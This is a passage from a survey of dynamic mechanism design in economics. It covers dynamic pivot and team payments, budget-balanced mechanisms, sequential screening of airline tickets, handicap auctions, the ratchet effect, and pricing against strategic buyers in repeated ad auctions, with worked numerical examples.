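A problem arises if the seller might also face a bidder who values the first item at 5 and has no use for the second. The first item should go to bidder 2, who values it at 6, but the new bidder could pretend to be bidder 1, buy it for 4 and leave. Raising the price of the first item above 6 would prevent this, but it would also turn away a bidder who wants only the first item and values it slightly more than bidder 2 does.

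Bergemann and Välimäki turn this reasoning into a uniqueness theorem. They assume that every agent might have a type that values one particular allocation today and nothing afterwards, or a type that values nothing. They also require efficient exit, meaning that an agent who can no longer affect any allocation neither pays nor receives money. Under these conditions, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism in which honesty and participation are optimal after every history. If the seller can rule out short-lived bidders, she has more freedom over timing. The survey also mentions a 2013 auction by Mierendorff that satisfies a stricter participation condition in a narrower class of problems.

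### Paying each agent the others' value

A simpler way to make honesty optimal is for the seller to pay each agent, in every period, the sum of the others' reported values. Added to her own value, this payment gives her the total social welfare, so she wants the seller to have correct information. Athey and Segal call this the team mechanism. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) had already used such payments for problems like taxi dispatch, where drivers may lie about their location to get more fares.

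The drawback is that with n agents, the seller pays out n − 1 times the total value, or 15 in the two-item example. She can recover money by charging each agent an amount that the agent cannot influence. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) describes the resulting family of mechanisms, in which each agent receives total welfare minus a charge that depends only on the others' types. Every mechanism in the family is periodic ex post incentive compatible. The charge is zero in the team mechanism and W₋ᵢ in the dynamic pivot mechanism.

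Cavallo and colleagues chose a charge that the seller computes once, from a known starting state. Each agent pays back, in equal instalments, what the others were initially expected to earn. The budget then balances on average and everyone is willing to join, but some may later want to quit. In one of their examples, an agent earns 0.4 per period, receives whatever the other agent earns, and pays a fixed 0.5. The other agent turns out to earn either 1 in every period or 0 in every period, with equal chance. If it is 0, the first agent loses 0.1 per period.

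Recomputing the charge from the current state would avoid this. Cavallo and colleagues rejected the idea because an agent could then use false reports to steer the others into a bad state and so lower her own charge. Bidder 2 would do this by taking the first item. The dynamic pivot mechanism does update the charge, but it bills an agent for the damage in the period when she causes it, as with bidder 2's price of 12.

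### Balancing the budget

If the seller's revenue counts as part of social welfare, collecting a surplus from the agents doesn't reduce welfare. But partners who share a project may have no outside party to receive a surplus or cover a deficit, so they need payments that sum to zero.

For a single period, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found such payments in 1979. With two agents, each receives a payment from the other equal to the value the other can expect given her report. This rewards her for her report's effect on the other agent. The payment she makes in return depends on an average over her possible types, not on the type she reports, so she cannot reduce it by lying.

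Repeating these payments every period does not work. The old averages are wrong for an agent who has learned something about the others, like the buyer who discovered that her rival's value was 10. The seller can update the averages only by using earlier reports, which then affect what the agents who made them owe.

Suppose only bidder 1 knows whether she has any use for either item. If she admits that she can use them, she wins the first, and her expected value from the second is ½·16 = 8, which she owes bidder 2 in the second period. If she claims to have no use for them, she owes him nothing in that period. What she owes in the first period is the same either way, so it doesn't affect her choice. Before subtracting what she owes, but counting the payments she receives, honesty is worth 15 to her and lying is worth 12. Subtracting the 8 reduces the value of honesty to 7, so she prefers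 to lie.

Athey and Segal instead pay each agent the change that her new report makes in the value the others expect from then on. After bidder 1 has won the first item, bidder 2 expects ½·6 = 3 from the second item. If bidder 1 then reports 16, his expectation falls to 0 and she pays him 3. If she reports 4, it rises to 6 and he pays her 3. Reporting 16 rather than 4 therefore costs her 6, the price she faced in the dynamic pivot mechanism, so she has the same reason to be honest.

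Bidder 1 owes bidder 2 nothing for his reports, because everyone already knows that he values the item at 6. In general, the others' reports may contain news, but if they are honest, the changes it causes average out to zero. This is true whatever an agent reported earlier, so no agent can reduce what she expects to owe by lying now. Bidder 1 also gains by being honest in the first period. Admitting that she can use the items cuts bidder 2's expected total from 12 to 3, which costs her 9, but she gets items worth 4 + 8 = 12 to her on average, so she gains 3.

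Balancing the budget makes the payments depend on averages over the others' new types, so honesty is optimal only in the Bayesian sense. The balanced mechanism also does not guarantee that everyone wants to take part. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, Athey and Segal can secure participation if agents are patient enough and their types keep changing so that today's type matters little in the long run.

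The dynamic pivot mechanism can run a deficit. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that its payments are never negative, but their proof assumes that the other agents could do at least as well without any given agent. That holds for bidders who only receive goods, but can fail when an agent supplies them. Suppose a buyer values a machine at 10 and its owner values it at 4. The trade creates a gain of 6 and needs both of them, so each has a marginal contribution of 6. The organiser must therefore collect 4 from the buyer and pay the owner 10, leaving a deficit of 6.

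The survey explains that, under further assumptions about types and payoffs, the dynamic pivot mechanism often raises the most money of any efficient mechanism that agents join voluntarily. When it does and still runs a deficit, no such mechanism can balance the budget. This extends a one-period result by Myerson and Satterthwaite. How often deficits occur depends partly on how types evolve, which Yoon examines for trade between one buyer and one seller.

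### Agents who arrive, leave or cannot be reached

So far the seller has dealt with the same agents in every period. Parkes and Singh, in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, study agents who arrive at random, such as customers who want a Wi-Fi connection in a café. Each customer's type consists of her arrival time, her departure time and her value for each sequence of decisions. Her type doesn't change after she arrives, so she reports it only once. However, she can also lie about when she arrived.

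Their mechanism follows the optimal policy of an MDP whose state records all reports and decisions so far. A customer pays her reported value for what she receives, minus the amount by which her arrival raised expected total value. The café can charge her as soon as it has made every decision that affects her. Friedman and Parkes had proposed an earlier version that sets her payment only in the final period, by comparing what happened with what the policy would have done without her. On average, she pays the same under both versions.

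To get customers to report their arrival honestly, the seller must be able to postpone a decision. Suppose the seller has one ticket and must accept or reject each customer on arrival. A patient customer values it at 5, and with probability 1/2 a second customer who values it at 9 will come later. If the patient customer announces herself at once, she gets the ticket, pays 4.5 on average and gains 0.5. If she hides until the evening, she gets the ticket for free when the second customer doesn't come, so she gains 2.5 on average. Her delay raises expected total value from 5 to 7, and she receives all of the increase. If the seller can hold the ticket back, the customer gains nothing by hiding.

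Parkes and Singh also require that adding a customer never lowers the expected total value, because otherwise she may refuse to take part. A robot that blocks other robots' paths would violate this condition. To avoid a deficit, they assume that newcomers never make the others better off, which rules out agents who both supply and use resources.

If types keep changing, a single report on arrival is not enough, because it gives an agent no reason to stay honest afterwards. Bergemann and Välimäki model arrivals by giving each agent an inactive type that values nothing, which she may enter or leave at random times, but she must still be able to report in every period. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2009), in *Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types*, drop this requirement and study agents who are sometimes out of reach while their types change. The seller must then plan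 around the types an absent agent might have by now, given her last report.

In some markets, a familiar auction gives the same result as these direct mechanisms. In *Auctions with Dynamic Populations*, Said (2010) considers a market where buyers and objects arrive at random. He shows that a sequence of ascending auctions, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, can reproduce the outcomes of an efficient dynamic VCG mechanism. Bidders reveal all their private information during the bidding, and their strategies do not depend on what happened in earlier auctions.

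### When one agent's information matters to another

The proof that agents report honestly fails if one agent knows something that affects another's value. Suppose bidder 1 has inspected a used machine. If it is good, it is worth 10 to her and 12 to her rival. If it is poor, it is worth 4 to her and 2 to him. Efficiency requires that she get the machine only when it is poor. Under the pivot rule, she would report a good machine as poor, pay the 2 that a poor machine is worth to her rival, and keep a machine worth 10 to her. No other price works either. To get her to report a poor machine honestly, the price can be at most 4 more than she would pay after reporting a good one, but to stop her from reporting a good machine as poor, it must be at least 10 more.

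The seller can avoid this problem by settling payments later. Mezzetti showed in 2004 that the seller can first allocate based on what agents know, then ask them how much value they received, and only then settle payments. If bidder 1 truthfully reports that the machine is good, her rival gets it and reports a value of 12, which the seller pays to bidder 1. This is more than the 10 she would get by keeping the machine. If the machine is poor, she gets 4 by keeping it, which is more than the 2 she would be paid if her rival got it. *Dynamic Mechanism Design for Markets with Strategic Resources* (2012) repeats these two stages in every round to obtain a generalised dynamic pivot mechanism.

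One weakness is that the rival's report of his realised value affects only bidder 1's payment, so honesty is optimal for him but not strictly better than lying. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) notes that Nath and Zoeter had found a version that made honesty strictly optimal for types that don't change, and that two-stage mechanisms need care over how agents learn the information they report. Liu's 2013 mechanism avoids the second stage, but it requires each agent's type to be a single number and payoffs to respond to these numbers in a suitably regular way.

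Correlated types cause a different problem. If bidder 1's type helps predict bidder 2's type tomorrow, W₋₁ depends on her report, and she might lower her charge by making his prospects look worse. The team mechanism has no such charge, so it still works when types are correlated, at its usual cost. Liu also uses the correlation, by checking an agent's report today against others' later reports.

### The burden of computation

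All these mechanisms assume that the seller can find the efficient policy. With ten agents who each have ten possible types, there are ten billion combinations of types to plan for. To set everyone's price in the dynamic pivot mechanism, the seller also has to solve the problem again without each agent in turn. Cavallo and colleagues describe exact planning as typically intractable for this reason.

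The problem is much easier when only one agent can act at a time and the other agents' types don't change, as with jobs waiting for a server. The seller can then use the Gittins index. With ten agents and ten possible types for each, the seller needs only 100 index values to determine the allocation. Cavallo and colleagues have the agents share the work of computing the policy.

Elsewhere the seller has to approximate the optimal policy, and Parkes and Singh left open how this affects incentives. If the policy is not optimal, an agent may be able to improve it, and her own payoff, by lying. Under team payments, her payoff is total welfare, which no lie can raise above the optimum, so she can gain at most the welfare lost by approximating. Parkes and Singh also left open the problem that a seller will often have, at best, incomplete and inaccurate information about how types are distributed.

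## How does the seller maximise revenue when values evolve?

In the two-item example, the dynamic pivot mechanism produces an expected total value of 15, of which bidder 1 keeps 3, bidder 2 keeps 1, and the seller collects 11. A revenue-maximising seller can collect all 15 by charging the bidders entry fees of 3 and 1 before the first sale and then running the same mechanism. This works because neither bidder yet knows anything that the seller doesn't. Both expect to break even, so they are willing to join. The seller has to collect the fees early because once bidder 1 learns that her second value is 4, she will not pay for the chance of it being 16.

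Buyers usually know something about their future values before they sign a contract. The seller then has to leave some of them a gain, called an information rent, and she may earn more if she reduces this rent by allocating inefficiently.

### Tickets with and without refunds

*Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998; final version 2000) studies a monopolist whose customers at first know only how likely they are to want the product. In the opening example, half of an airline's potential customers are leisure travellers, who value a ticket at $600. The other half are business travellers, who will value it at either $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. An extra passenger costs the airline almost nothing.

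If the airline waits until everyone knows whether they want to fly, its best price is $600. Three quarters of the customers buy, and the airline earns $450 per potential customer. If it sells in advance, it can offer a non-refundable ticket for $600 and a fully refundable one for $1,000. A business traveller would lose $100 on average with the cheaper ticket, so she chooses the refundable one. A leisure traveller gains nothing from either, and Courty and Li assume that she chooses the cheaper one. The airline earns ½·600 + ½·½·1,000 = $550 per potential customer, which is the entire value of the flights. Courty and Li give the two profits as almost $600 and $800 per traveller, which would be right if half of the people who actually fly were business travellers.

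The airline can capture the full value of the flights here because business trips are so uncertain. Suppose instead that a business traveller wants to fly with probability 0.7. She would now gain $100 on average from the cheaper ticket, so the airline must cut the price of the refundable ticket to about $857 to leave her at least as well off. It earns $600 per potential customer, compared with $510 if it waits. The flights are worth $650 per potential customer, and the remaining $50 is the business travellers' rent. If the cheaper ticket came with a $300 refund, it would be worth another 0.3·300 = $90 to a business traveller, and the rent would nearly double. Refusing refunds makes the cheaper ticket unattractive to people who often cancel.

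This policy can be inefficient, because a leisure traveller who loses interest in her trip has no reason to give up the seat. In Courty and Li's model with two types of traveller, the business traveller's refund equals the airline's cost per passenger, so she flies exactly when she values the trip at more than that cost. The airline sets only the leisure refund away from cost. If business travellers tend to value flights more, the leisure refund is above cost, and some leisure travellers hand back seats they value at more than the cost. If the groups differ mainly in how uncertain they are about their values, the leisure refund may be below cost, in which case too many leisure travellers fly.

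Ghili's *An Empirical Analysis of Sequential Screening* uses a pricing experiment at a low-cost carrier in India to estimate how customers' uncertainty resolves over time. In its simulations, the airline does best by committing to a 10% discount on seat selection for customers who buy it early.

### The rent from a first-period value

With many possible types and periods, the seller needs a general way to calculate rents. Suppose there is only one period, the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the item costs the seller nothing. A price of ½ maximises revenue, even though selling to every buyer would be efficient. To also sell to buyers with a value of 0.4, the seller would have to lower the price for everyone with a higher value.

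Over many periods, the seller's revenue depends on how much a higher first-period value raises later values. Each later value can be written as a function of the first-period value and random shocks that are independent of it. The impulse response Iₜ is how much the value in period t rises per unit increase in the first-period value, with the shocks held fixed.

Let U(v) be the expected total gain of a buyer whose first value is v, and let xₜ be 1 if she gets the item in period t and 0 otherwise. A buyer whose first value is slightly higher, v + h, could report v and afterwards make the reports that the first buyer would have made after the same shocks. She would receive the same items at the same prices, but the item in period t would be worth h·Iₜ more to her. Honest reporting has to leave her at least as well off, so for small h

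U(v + h) − U(v) ≥ h·E[sum over t of δ^(t−1)·Iₜ·xₜ]

The buyer with value v could likewise imitate the one with v + h, which limits the difference from above. As h shrinks, the two limits meet, and the sum in brackets gives the exact rate at which the rent rises with the first value:

U′(v) = E[sum over t of δ^(t−1)·Iₜ·xₜ]

Pavan and colleagues call this an envelope formula and prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, it holds in every incentive-compatible mechanism. Because the formula does not include payments, two mechanisms that always allocate in the same way and leave the lowest type with the same gain must raise the same expected revenue. Myerson proved the one-period version in 1981.

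The seller's revenue is the total value of the items minus the buyers' rents. Let F(v) be the share of buyers with first values below v, and f(v) the density at v. An item that goes to buyers with first value v₁ in period t raises the rent of everyone with a higher first value by Iₜ per unit of difference. There are 1 − F(v₁) such buyers, compared with a density of f(v₁) at v₁ itself. The seller therefore values the sale at

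φₜ = vₜ − Iₜ·(1 − F(v₁))/f(v₁)

This is the dynamic virtual value. The seller maximises revenue by maximising its expected discounted total minus her costs, just as an efficient seller would maximise total value. If today's sales do not affect tomorrow's values, she sells whenever the virtual value exceeds her cost.

The impulse response does not measure how well the first value predicts later ones. If the second value is the first plus noise, the impulse response is 1 even when the noise is large enough to make the prediction poor. This is why Pavan and colleagues prefer their term to Baron and Besanko's "informativeness".

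Pavan and colleagues require only that buyers want to join at the start. The seller can stop them from leaving later by asking for a large enough deposit, unless the rules forbid mechanisms that could leave a buyer with a loss.

### When the effect of the first value fades

Suppose each value is r times the previous one plus independent noise, and the first value is uniform on [0, 1]. Then Iₜ = r^(t−1) and (1 − F(v₁))/f(v₁) = 1 − v₁, so the seller deducts r^(t−1)·(1 − v₁) from the value in period t. With r = 0.5 and a first value of 0.6, the deductions are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first three periods. If the item costs nothing to supply, an efficient seller would sell whenever the value is positive, but a seller who maximises revenue requires a value of at least 0.2 from this buyer in the second period and 0.1 in the third. The distortion therefore fades over time, and if r is 0 it disappears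 after the first period.

The seller can achieve this with a simple menu. Take two periods with r = 0.5, no discounting, and noise that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Values can be negative if the item would be a burden. The seller offers the first item at 0.5. She also sells options on the second item. A buyer who pays (0.5 − p)² today may buy it tomorrow at price p. A buyer with first value v₁ does best by choosing p = (1 − v₁)/2, which equals the second-period deduction.

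| First value | Fee today | Price tomorrow | Chance that she buys | Chance under efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The buyer with a first value of 1 faces no distortion, because nobody has a higher first value and so a sale to that buyer raises no one else's rent. On average, the seller earns 0.167 from the second item. If she instead waited until the second period and posted one price for everyone, the best price would be 0.375 and she would earn 0.141 on average.

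Distortions do not always shrink steadily. If the second value rises by 1.5 for each unit of the first, and the third by 0.5 for each unit of the second, the deductions for the same buyer are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The impulse response can also be negative, in which case the seller sells too much. This can happen when Courty and Li's travellers differ in how uncertain they are. In Battaglini's model, where the buyer's value is always either high or low, the allocation becomes permanently efficient the first time her value is high.

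### A permanent handicap

If r = 1, the first value never loses its effect. If a buyer's first value was 0.6, the seller deducts 0.4 from her value in every period, however much it has changed since.

With several buyers, the deductions act as handicaps. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction* (Eső and Szentes, 2007) studies the sale of one item, such as an oil field, to buyers who start with rough estimates of its value. The seller can let them run tests but cannot see what the results mean to them. In the first round of the handicap auction, each buyer buys a price premium from a menu where smaller premiums cost more. The buyers then learn their values and bid in a second-price auction with no reserve price, and the winner pays the second-highest bid plus her premium.

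If first estimates are uniform on [0, 1] and the tests add an independent amount, a buyer with estimate v chooses a premium of 1 − v. Suppose two buyers start with estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, so their premiums are 0.1 and 0.4. After the tests, their values are 0.65 and 0.85. Each bids her value minus her premium, so the bids are 0.55 and 0.45. The first buyer wins and pays 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, although the item is worth more to the second. This inefficiency helps the seller because it discourages buyers with high estimates from choosing larger premiums, which cost less up front.

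With one buyer, the auction becomes a menu of options like the one above. In a numerical example, Eső and Szentes let the tests add an amount drawn from a standard logistic distribution. The buyer can pay about 0.31 for the right to buy at a price of 1, or about 0.81 for the right to take the item at no further charge. With more buyers, competition makes each option less valuable, so the fees fall.

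Pavan and colleagues extend this to a good that the seller auctions repeatedly and that bidders learn about only by using it. Each win adds a correction to the bidder's previous estimate, so a higher first estimate raises every later one by the same amount, and the impulse response is always 1. In each period, the seller computes every bidder's Gittins index after subtracting her cost and the bidder's permanent handicap, then serves the bidder with the highest index if it is positive. A new brand that reported a low value on the first day may therefore keep losing slots it should win, even after its campaign succeeds.

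### Who profits from new information?

In the option example, the buyer learns her second value privately, and only she can decide whether to use the option. The seller still earns 0.167 from the second item, the same as if the seller could observe the noise directly, so the buyer gets no additional rent from this later information. She earns rent only from what she knew when she signed, because the seller can charge her in advance for the expected benefit of information she does not yet have.

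Eső and Szentes prove this for the case where the seller controls access to the new information. They separate this information from what the buyer already knows by replacing her final value with its rank among the values she had thought possible. Learning that her value is at the 80th percentile of what she expected is news to her whatever her first estimate was. They show that a seller who can release the news without seeing it earns as much as one who can see it. Their proof assumes, roughly, that the estimate and the news are substitutes, so that a higher estimate does not make good news more valuable.

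The seller should therefore release all the information she can. Ganuza reached the opposite conclusion in 2004 for a seller who has to use a second-price auction and inform the bidders before they act. In that setting, better information makes the outcome more efficient, but the bidders keep much of the benefit. In the handicap auction, they choose their premiums before they learn anything new, so the seller can charge for the benefit in advance.

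### The virtual-pivot mechanism

Kakade and colleagues show that the seller can also avoid paying rent for new information in many longer relationships, even when she does not control what buyers learn. Their method requires the first signal to be independent of the later ones and to enter the buyer's value in one of two simple ways. Values are multiplicatively separable if

value in period t = A(first signal) × B(later signals, actions)

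Values are additively separable if they are the sum of A(first signal) × C(actions) and a term that depends on the later signals. In both cases, the seller's objective becomes social welfare with weights and added terms that depend on the first reports and on her actions. She can therefore run the dynamic pivot mechanism on these adjusted values from the second period on.

Online advertising is a multiplicative example. An advertiser knows its profit per sale from the start and learns over time what share of displays lead to a sale. Suppose the profit per sale is uniformly distributed between $0 and $100. An advertiser with a profit of s dollars gets a weight of 1 − (100 − s)/s, which is 0.75 at $80 and 1/3 at $60. The seller excludes advertisers with a profit below $50 because their weight would be negative.

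If 10% of displays lead to a sale for the first advertiser and 15% for the second, a display is worth $8 to the first and $9 to the second. The weighted values are $6 and $3, so the first wins. If neither has anything left to learn, the first pays 3/0.75 = $4, the value at which its weighted value would equal its rival's, on top of what it paid at the start.

With a single advertiser, the mechanism simplifies further to a constant price per display. If a display costs the seller $3, she sells to the $80 advertiser whenever 0.75 times its value is at least $3, which is the same as charging $4 per display for as long as the relationship lasts. The advertiser chooses this price from a menu at the start, where a lower price requires a larger up-front payment. The price stays constant even if everyone knows that the conversion rate will rise or fall.

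Kakade and colleagues ask buyers to report their whole history in every period. A buyer who lied about her profit in the first period can then correct the figure in the second, although her weight stays the same. This makes honesty optimal from the second period on, even if she lied earlier, because the argument for the dynamic pivot mechanism applies to the adjusted values. Kakade and colleagues then only have to check that honesty is optimal in the first period.

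The approach allows later signals to depend on the whole past, whereas Pavan and colleagues' main test of incentives requires the buyer's current type to capture everything she knows about her future. But Pavan and colleagues can handle some processes that are not separable, such as one in which a small rise in today's value moves tomorrow's value more when today's value is already high.

### When the first-order approach fails

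So far, the seller has found her allocation by considering only small lies about the first value and making sure that the lowest type takes part. This method, called the first-order approach, gives an upper bound on revenue, but the seller still has to check that buyers will not tell other lies. In the option example they will not, because the seller designed the menu so that each buyer prefers the option meant for her.

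The check can fail for ordinary processes. Suppose a buyer's first value is uniform on [0, 1] and the seller has one item to sell in the second period. With probability 0.9 the buyer's value stays the same, and otherwise she draws a new one from the same distribution. A higher first value raises the second only if the value stays the same, so the impulse response is 1 in that case and 0 after a new draw. If the first value was 0.3, the seller deducts 0.7 from an unchanged value and nothing from a new one, and so wants to sell at a second value of 0.2 or 0.4 but not at 0.3.

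No prices can make this work. A buyer with a second value of 0.2 will pay at most 0.2 extra to get the item. A buyer whose value is still 0.3 could therefore report 0.2, get the item and gain at least 0.1. A seller who could see whether the value had changed would avoid this problem, so in this case she does lose revenue because the new information is private. Pavan and colleagues discuss a process of this kind and credit Battaglini and Lamba with pointing out the difficulty in 2012.

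Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Optimal dynamic contracting*, show that such failures are normal. For all but exceptional processes, the first-order solution violates incentive compatibility once the parties interact frequently enough. They note that most of the examples economists have solved satisfy a strong monotonicity condition, under which the first-order approach works. These examples may therefore make the approach seem more widely applicable than it is.

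Pavan and colleagues had already accepted that the conditions for the approach are "by no means generic", but they offer several tests that a seller can apply to a candidate allocation. The strictest requires that a higher report never reduce what the buyer receives in any period. Repeated auctions fail this test when bidders learn about the good by using it, because a higher bid today may win a trial that disappoints the bidder, who then wins less often later. These auctions pass a weaker test, which requires only that a higher report increase the expected discounted total of what the buyer receives, with each period weighted by its impulse response.

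Other conditions apply directly to the process. When today's sales do not affect later values, it is enough that:

- the ratio f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as the first value rises;
- a higher value today makes higher values tomorrow more likely;
- the impulse response does not increase with the buyer's values.

The deduction then never grows as reports rise. The process with a constant r between 0 and 1 and a uniform first value meets all three conditions. The process that occasionally draws a new value does not meet them all, because its impulse response jumps from 0 to 1 and back as the second value passes the first.

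When the first-order approach fails, a seller can restrict herself to monotonic contracts. Battaglini and Lamba give a numerical example in which these are approximately optimal. Garrett and Pavan found in 2013 that, for managers' pay, the main features of the best contract still hold even when the approach is invalid. Pavan and colleagues leave open whether this is true more generally.

The envelope formula also changes if some lies are impossible. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, considers AI agents that can hide an ability but cannot fake one they lack. If low types cannot imitate high ones, the upper limit on U(v + h) − U(v) no longer applies, and the rent may rise faster than the formula predicts. Tian also subtracts this possible extra rent to obtain a "verification-adjusted" virtual surplus. In a case where types follow the process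 with a constant r, the distortion from private information still shrinks by the same factor each period, but an additional distortion from hidden actions need not shrink.

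## Why are reports unreliable data about changing values?

So far, the seller has known how buyers' values change and has used this knowledge to set payments that make honest reports worthwhile. A seller who lacks this knowledge may try to learn how values change from the reports, but buyers may then lie to get lower prices later.

Buyers hide high values because the seller would respond by raising later prices. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 in each of two periods. She pays a fixed 5 for the first item, and the seller then sets the second price equal to her first report. If she reports 10, she gains 5 on the first item and nothing on the second. If she reports 5, she gains 5 on each, and an even lower report would earn her more.

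When online advertising exchanges use past bids to set reserve prices, the lowest prices at which they will sell, advertisers do better by bidding less than their values. Deng explains in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* (2020) that exchanges turned to such reserves because repeated second-price auctions earned them much less than they could have.

### A lower value or a lower report?

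Suppose a buyer reports 10 every week for months and then starts to report 5. If her value has fallen to 5, the seller should lower the price, but if it is still 10, lowering the price rewards a lie. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the seller sees the same reports in both cases and collecting more of them won't show which is true.

The seller needs outside knowledge of how values move to tell a real change from a false report. If the buyer is a hotel, public booking figures might show whether demand has fallen. If the seller knows that the value can't move by more than 1 a week, she can reject a report that it suddenly fell from 10 to 5, although the buyer could still fake a decline of 1 a week. Paes Leme and colleagues assume such a limit in their work on pricing.

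The payments that make agents report honestly usually depend on how their values change. A seller who doesn't yet know how values change has to learn it from the agents' reports, which may be dishonest until the payments are right. Sellers who learn as they go, including those learning VCG prices, therefore often settle for approximate truthfulness.

### Testing reports against a known law

A seller who knows the probability distribution of a buyer's values can use it to check reports, even without charging anyone. Suppose a university lets a laboratory use a shared machine for free. Each day the machine is worth either 10 or 2 to the laboratory, with equal probability and independently of other days, and the university wants to lend it only when it is worth 10. The laboratory would gain an average of 5 a day by reporting honestly and 6 by always reporting 10, but the university would soon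 notice too many high reports.

The university could allow the laboratory exactly 50 high reports in 100 days. If the laboratory uses one on a day when the machine is worth 2, it has one fewer left for the days when the machine is worth 10. Jackson and Sonnenschein developed this idea of linking many decisions in 2007. Under such a quota, an agent can lie only by permuting her reports among her true types (*Credible Persuasion*, 2022).

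Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, state the general condition. Let f(θ) be the share of periods in which the agent's type is θ, and let σ(r|θ) be the probability that she reports r when it is. Her plan is undetectable if, for every r,

sum over θ of f(θ)·σ(r|θ) = f(r)

With two equally likely types, she must then overstate her value as often as she understates it. If the laboratory lies with probability q on each kind of day, it earns ½·(1 − q)·10 + ½·q·2 = 5 − 4q, which is highest when it never lies.

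Doval and Smolin prove that if the seller deals with one infinitely patient agent whose types are independent draws from a known distribution, she only has to deter undetectable lies. Their mechanism divides time into blocks and allocates according to the agent's reports in the first part of each block. It then generates artificial reports until the expected totals match the known distribution. An agent who makes too many high reports early in a block therefore gets fewer later.

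Some undetectable lies are still profitable. Suppose the university needs the machine on days when the laboratory values it at 10, so it offers the machine only when the laboratory reports its other value. The laboratory can then swap its two reports. It still reports 10 half the time, but now earns an average of 5 a day instead of 1. Doval and Smolin cite a 2024 result by Rahman, which implies that an allocation rule leaves no profitable undetectable lie exactly when some payments would make it incentive compatible. Frequency tests can therefore replace payments, but they don't let a seller who can already charge money implement any new allocations.

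If today's value helps predict tomorrow's, the seller can also check how often reports change. Suppose the laboratory's value switches between 2 and 10 with probability 0.1 each day. If the laboratory alternates between the two reports every day, it will report 10 with the right frequency but change its report far too often. Escobar and Toikka showed in 2013 that a construction similar to a quota can achieve efficiency in repeated games with private values that follow a Markov process. A laboratory that always reported 10 when its value was 2, and 2 when its value was 10, would still pass both tests, because its reports would change exactly as often as its true values.

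The seller also has to allow for chance. Over 100 independent days, the number of honest high reports typically differs from 50 by about 5, so a test that rarely punishes honest agents will miss a few lies. A longer record reduces this problem, but it doesn't help a seller who is unsure of the correct share. If the seller knows only that the machine is worth 10 on between 30% and 60% of days, the laboratory can report 10 on 60% of days whatever the true share is. She can therefore use frequency tests to enforce a law she already knows, but not to learn it.

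### What buyers learn from the seller

Repeated dealings also reveal the seller's information to the buyer, which is the main subject of Doval and Smolin's paper. In their opening example, a seller knows whether demand is permanently low or high, and the buyer considers both equally likely. The buyer's value is either 1/2 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 is 1/3 if demand is low and 2/3 if demand is high.

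For a single sale, the seller could commit to giving the item away if demand is low and charging 1.5 if it is high. A buyer with a value of 1 thinks there is a 2/3 chance that demand is high, so she expects to pay 1. A buyer with a value of 1/2 thinks the chance is 1/3, so she expects to pay 1/2. Both are just willing to agree before they learn the price, and the seller earns 0.75 on average, which is the item's entire expected value. If the seller repeats this offer, the buyer knows the price after one period, so she keeps taking the item if it is free and stops buying it if it costs 1.5.

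Doval and Smolin call a mechanism calibrated if agents who know everything its repeated use would reveal still do best by participating and reporting honestly. They show that if the seller's information doesn't directly affect what agents want, she can do no better than use the mechanism that would be best if everyone had that information. In the example, she charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns her about 0.58 per period. Making the mechanism depend on past reports would let her test their frequencies, but it would not help her hide what she knows.

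### Why a patient buyer defeats any learning algorithm

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who doesn't know how the buyer's values are distributed. The setting is advertising exchanges, where advertisers target such narrow groups of users that many auctions attract only one bidder. In each of T rounds, the seller posts a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer's value in each round is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that only she knows. The seller announces the pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer chooses the strategy that earns her the most against it.

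Standard learning algorithms do badly against a buyer who refuses prices below her value. Suppose she values every item at 0.9 but refuses any price above 0.1. The algorithm learns to charge 0.1, and given her refusals, no other fixed price would have earned more. By the usual measure, the seller has almost no regret, even though an honest buyer would have paid 0.8 more per round. A faster algorithm only lowers the price sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore measure regret against the best fixed price for a buyer who accepts whenever the price is below her value.

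Let T_γ be the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to the T rounds, where the weights never rise over time. Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm there is a value distribution for which the seller's regret is at least T_γ/12. A fully patient buyer gives every round a weight of 1, so T_γ equals T and the seller's regret averages at least 1/12 per round, however long she has to learn.

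The proof reduces the repeated sale to a single sale. Suppose a patient buyer has the same value v in every round. Each of her strategies gives her some share of the items for some average payment, so the seller's algorithm is in effect a menu of these pairs. She chooses the best option for her value, and refusing every price gives her zero, so the menu is an incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism for one sale. Even with a million rounds to learn, the seller therefore earns no more per round than a single offer could earn from a buyer the seller knows nothing about.

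No single offer works well for every value. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, even the best menu earns 1/4 less on average than a seller who knew each value would, so the shortfall is at least 1/4 for some value. Amin and colleagues use the looser figure of 1/12. For an impatient buyer, they weight the rounds by γₜ and show that the same argument still gives a lower bound.

A buyer's incentive to lie can defeat the seller even when the buyer's value never changes. Information about other buyers can help. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020) sets each bidder's reserve price from the other bidders' bids, so no bidder can lower her own reserve by bidding less. Even with fully patient bidders, the seller can come within any chosen percentage of the revenue from the best one-period auction. However, the seller still loses that percentage in every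 round, and the method assumes that all bidders' values come from the same distribution.

### How impatience helps the seller

Buyers are often less patient than sellers. A film's advertiser gains little from an ad shown after the film's release, while the website selling the ad space can wait for its revenue. If each round is worth 0.9 times the one before to the buyer, T_γ is never more than 10, and the lower bound for the whole relationship is less than 1.

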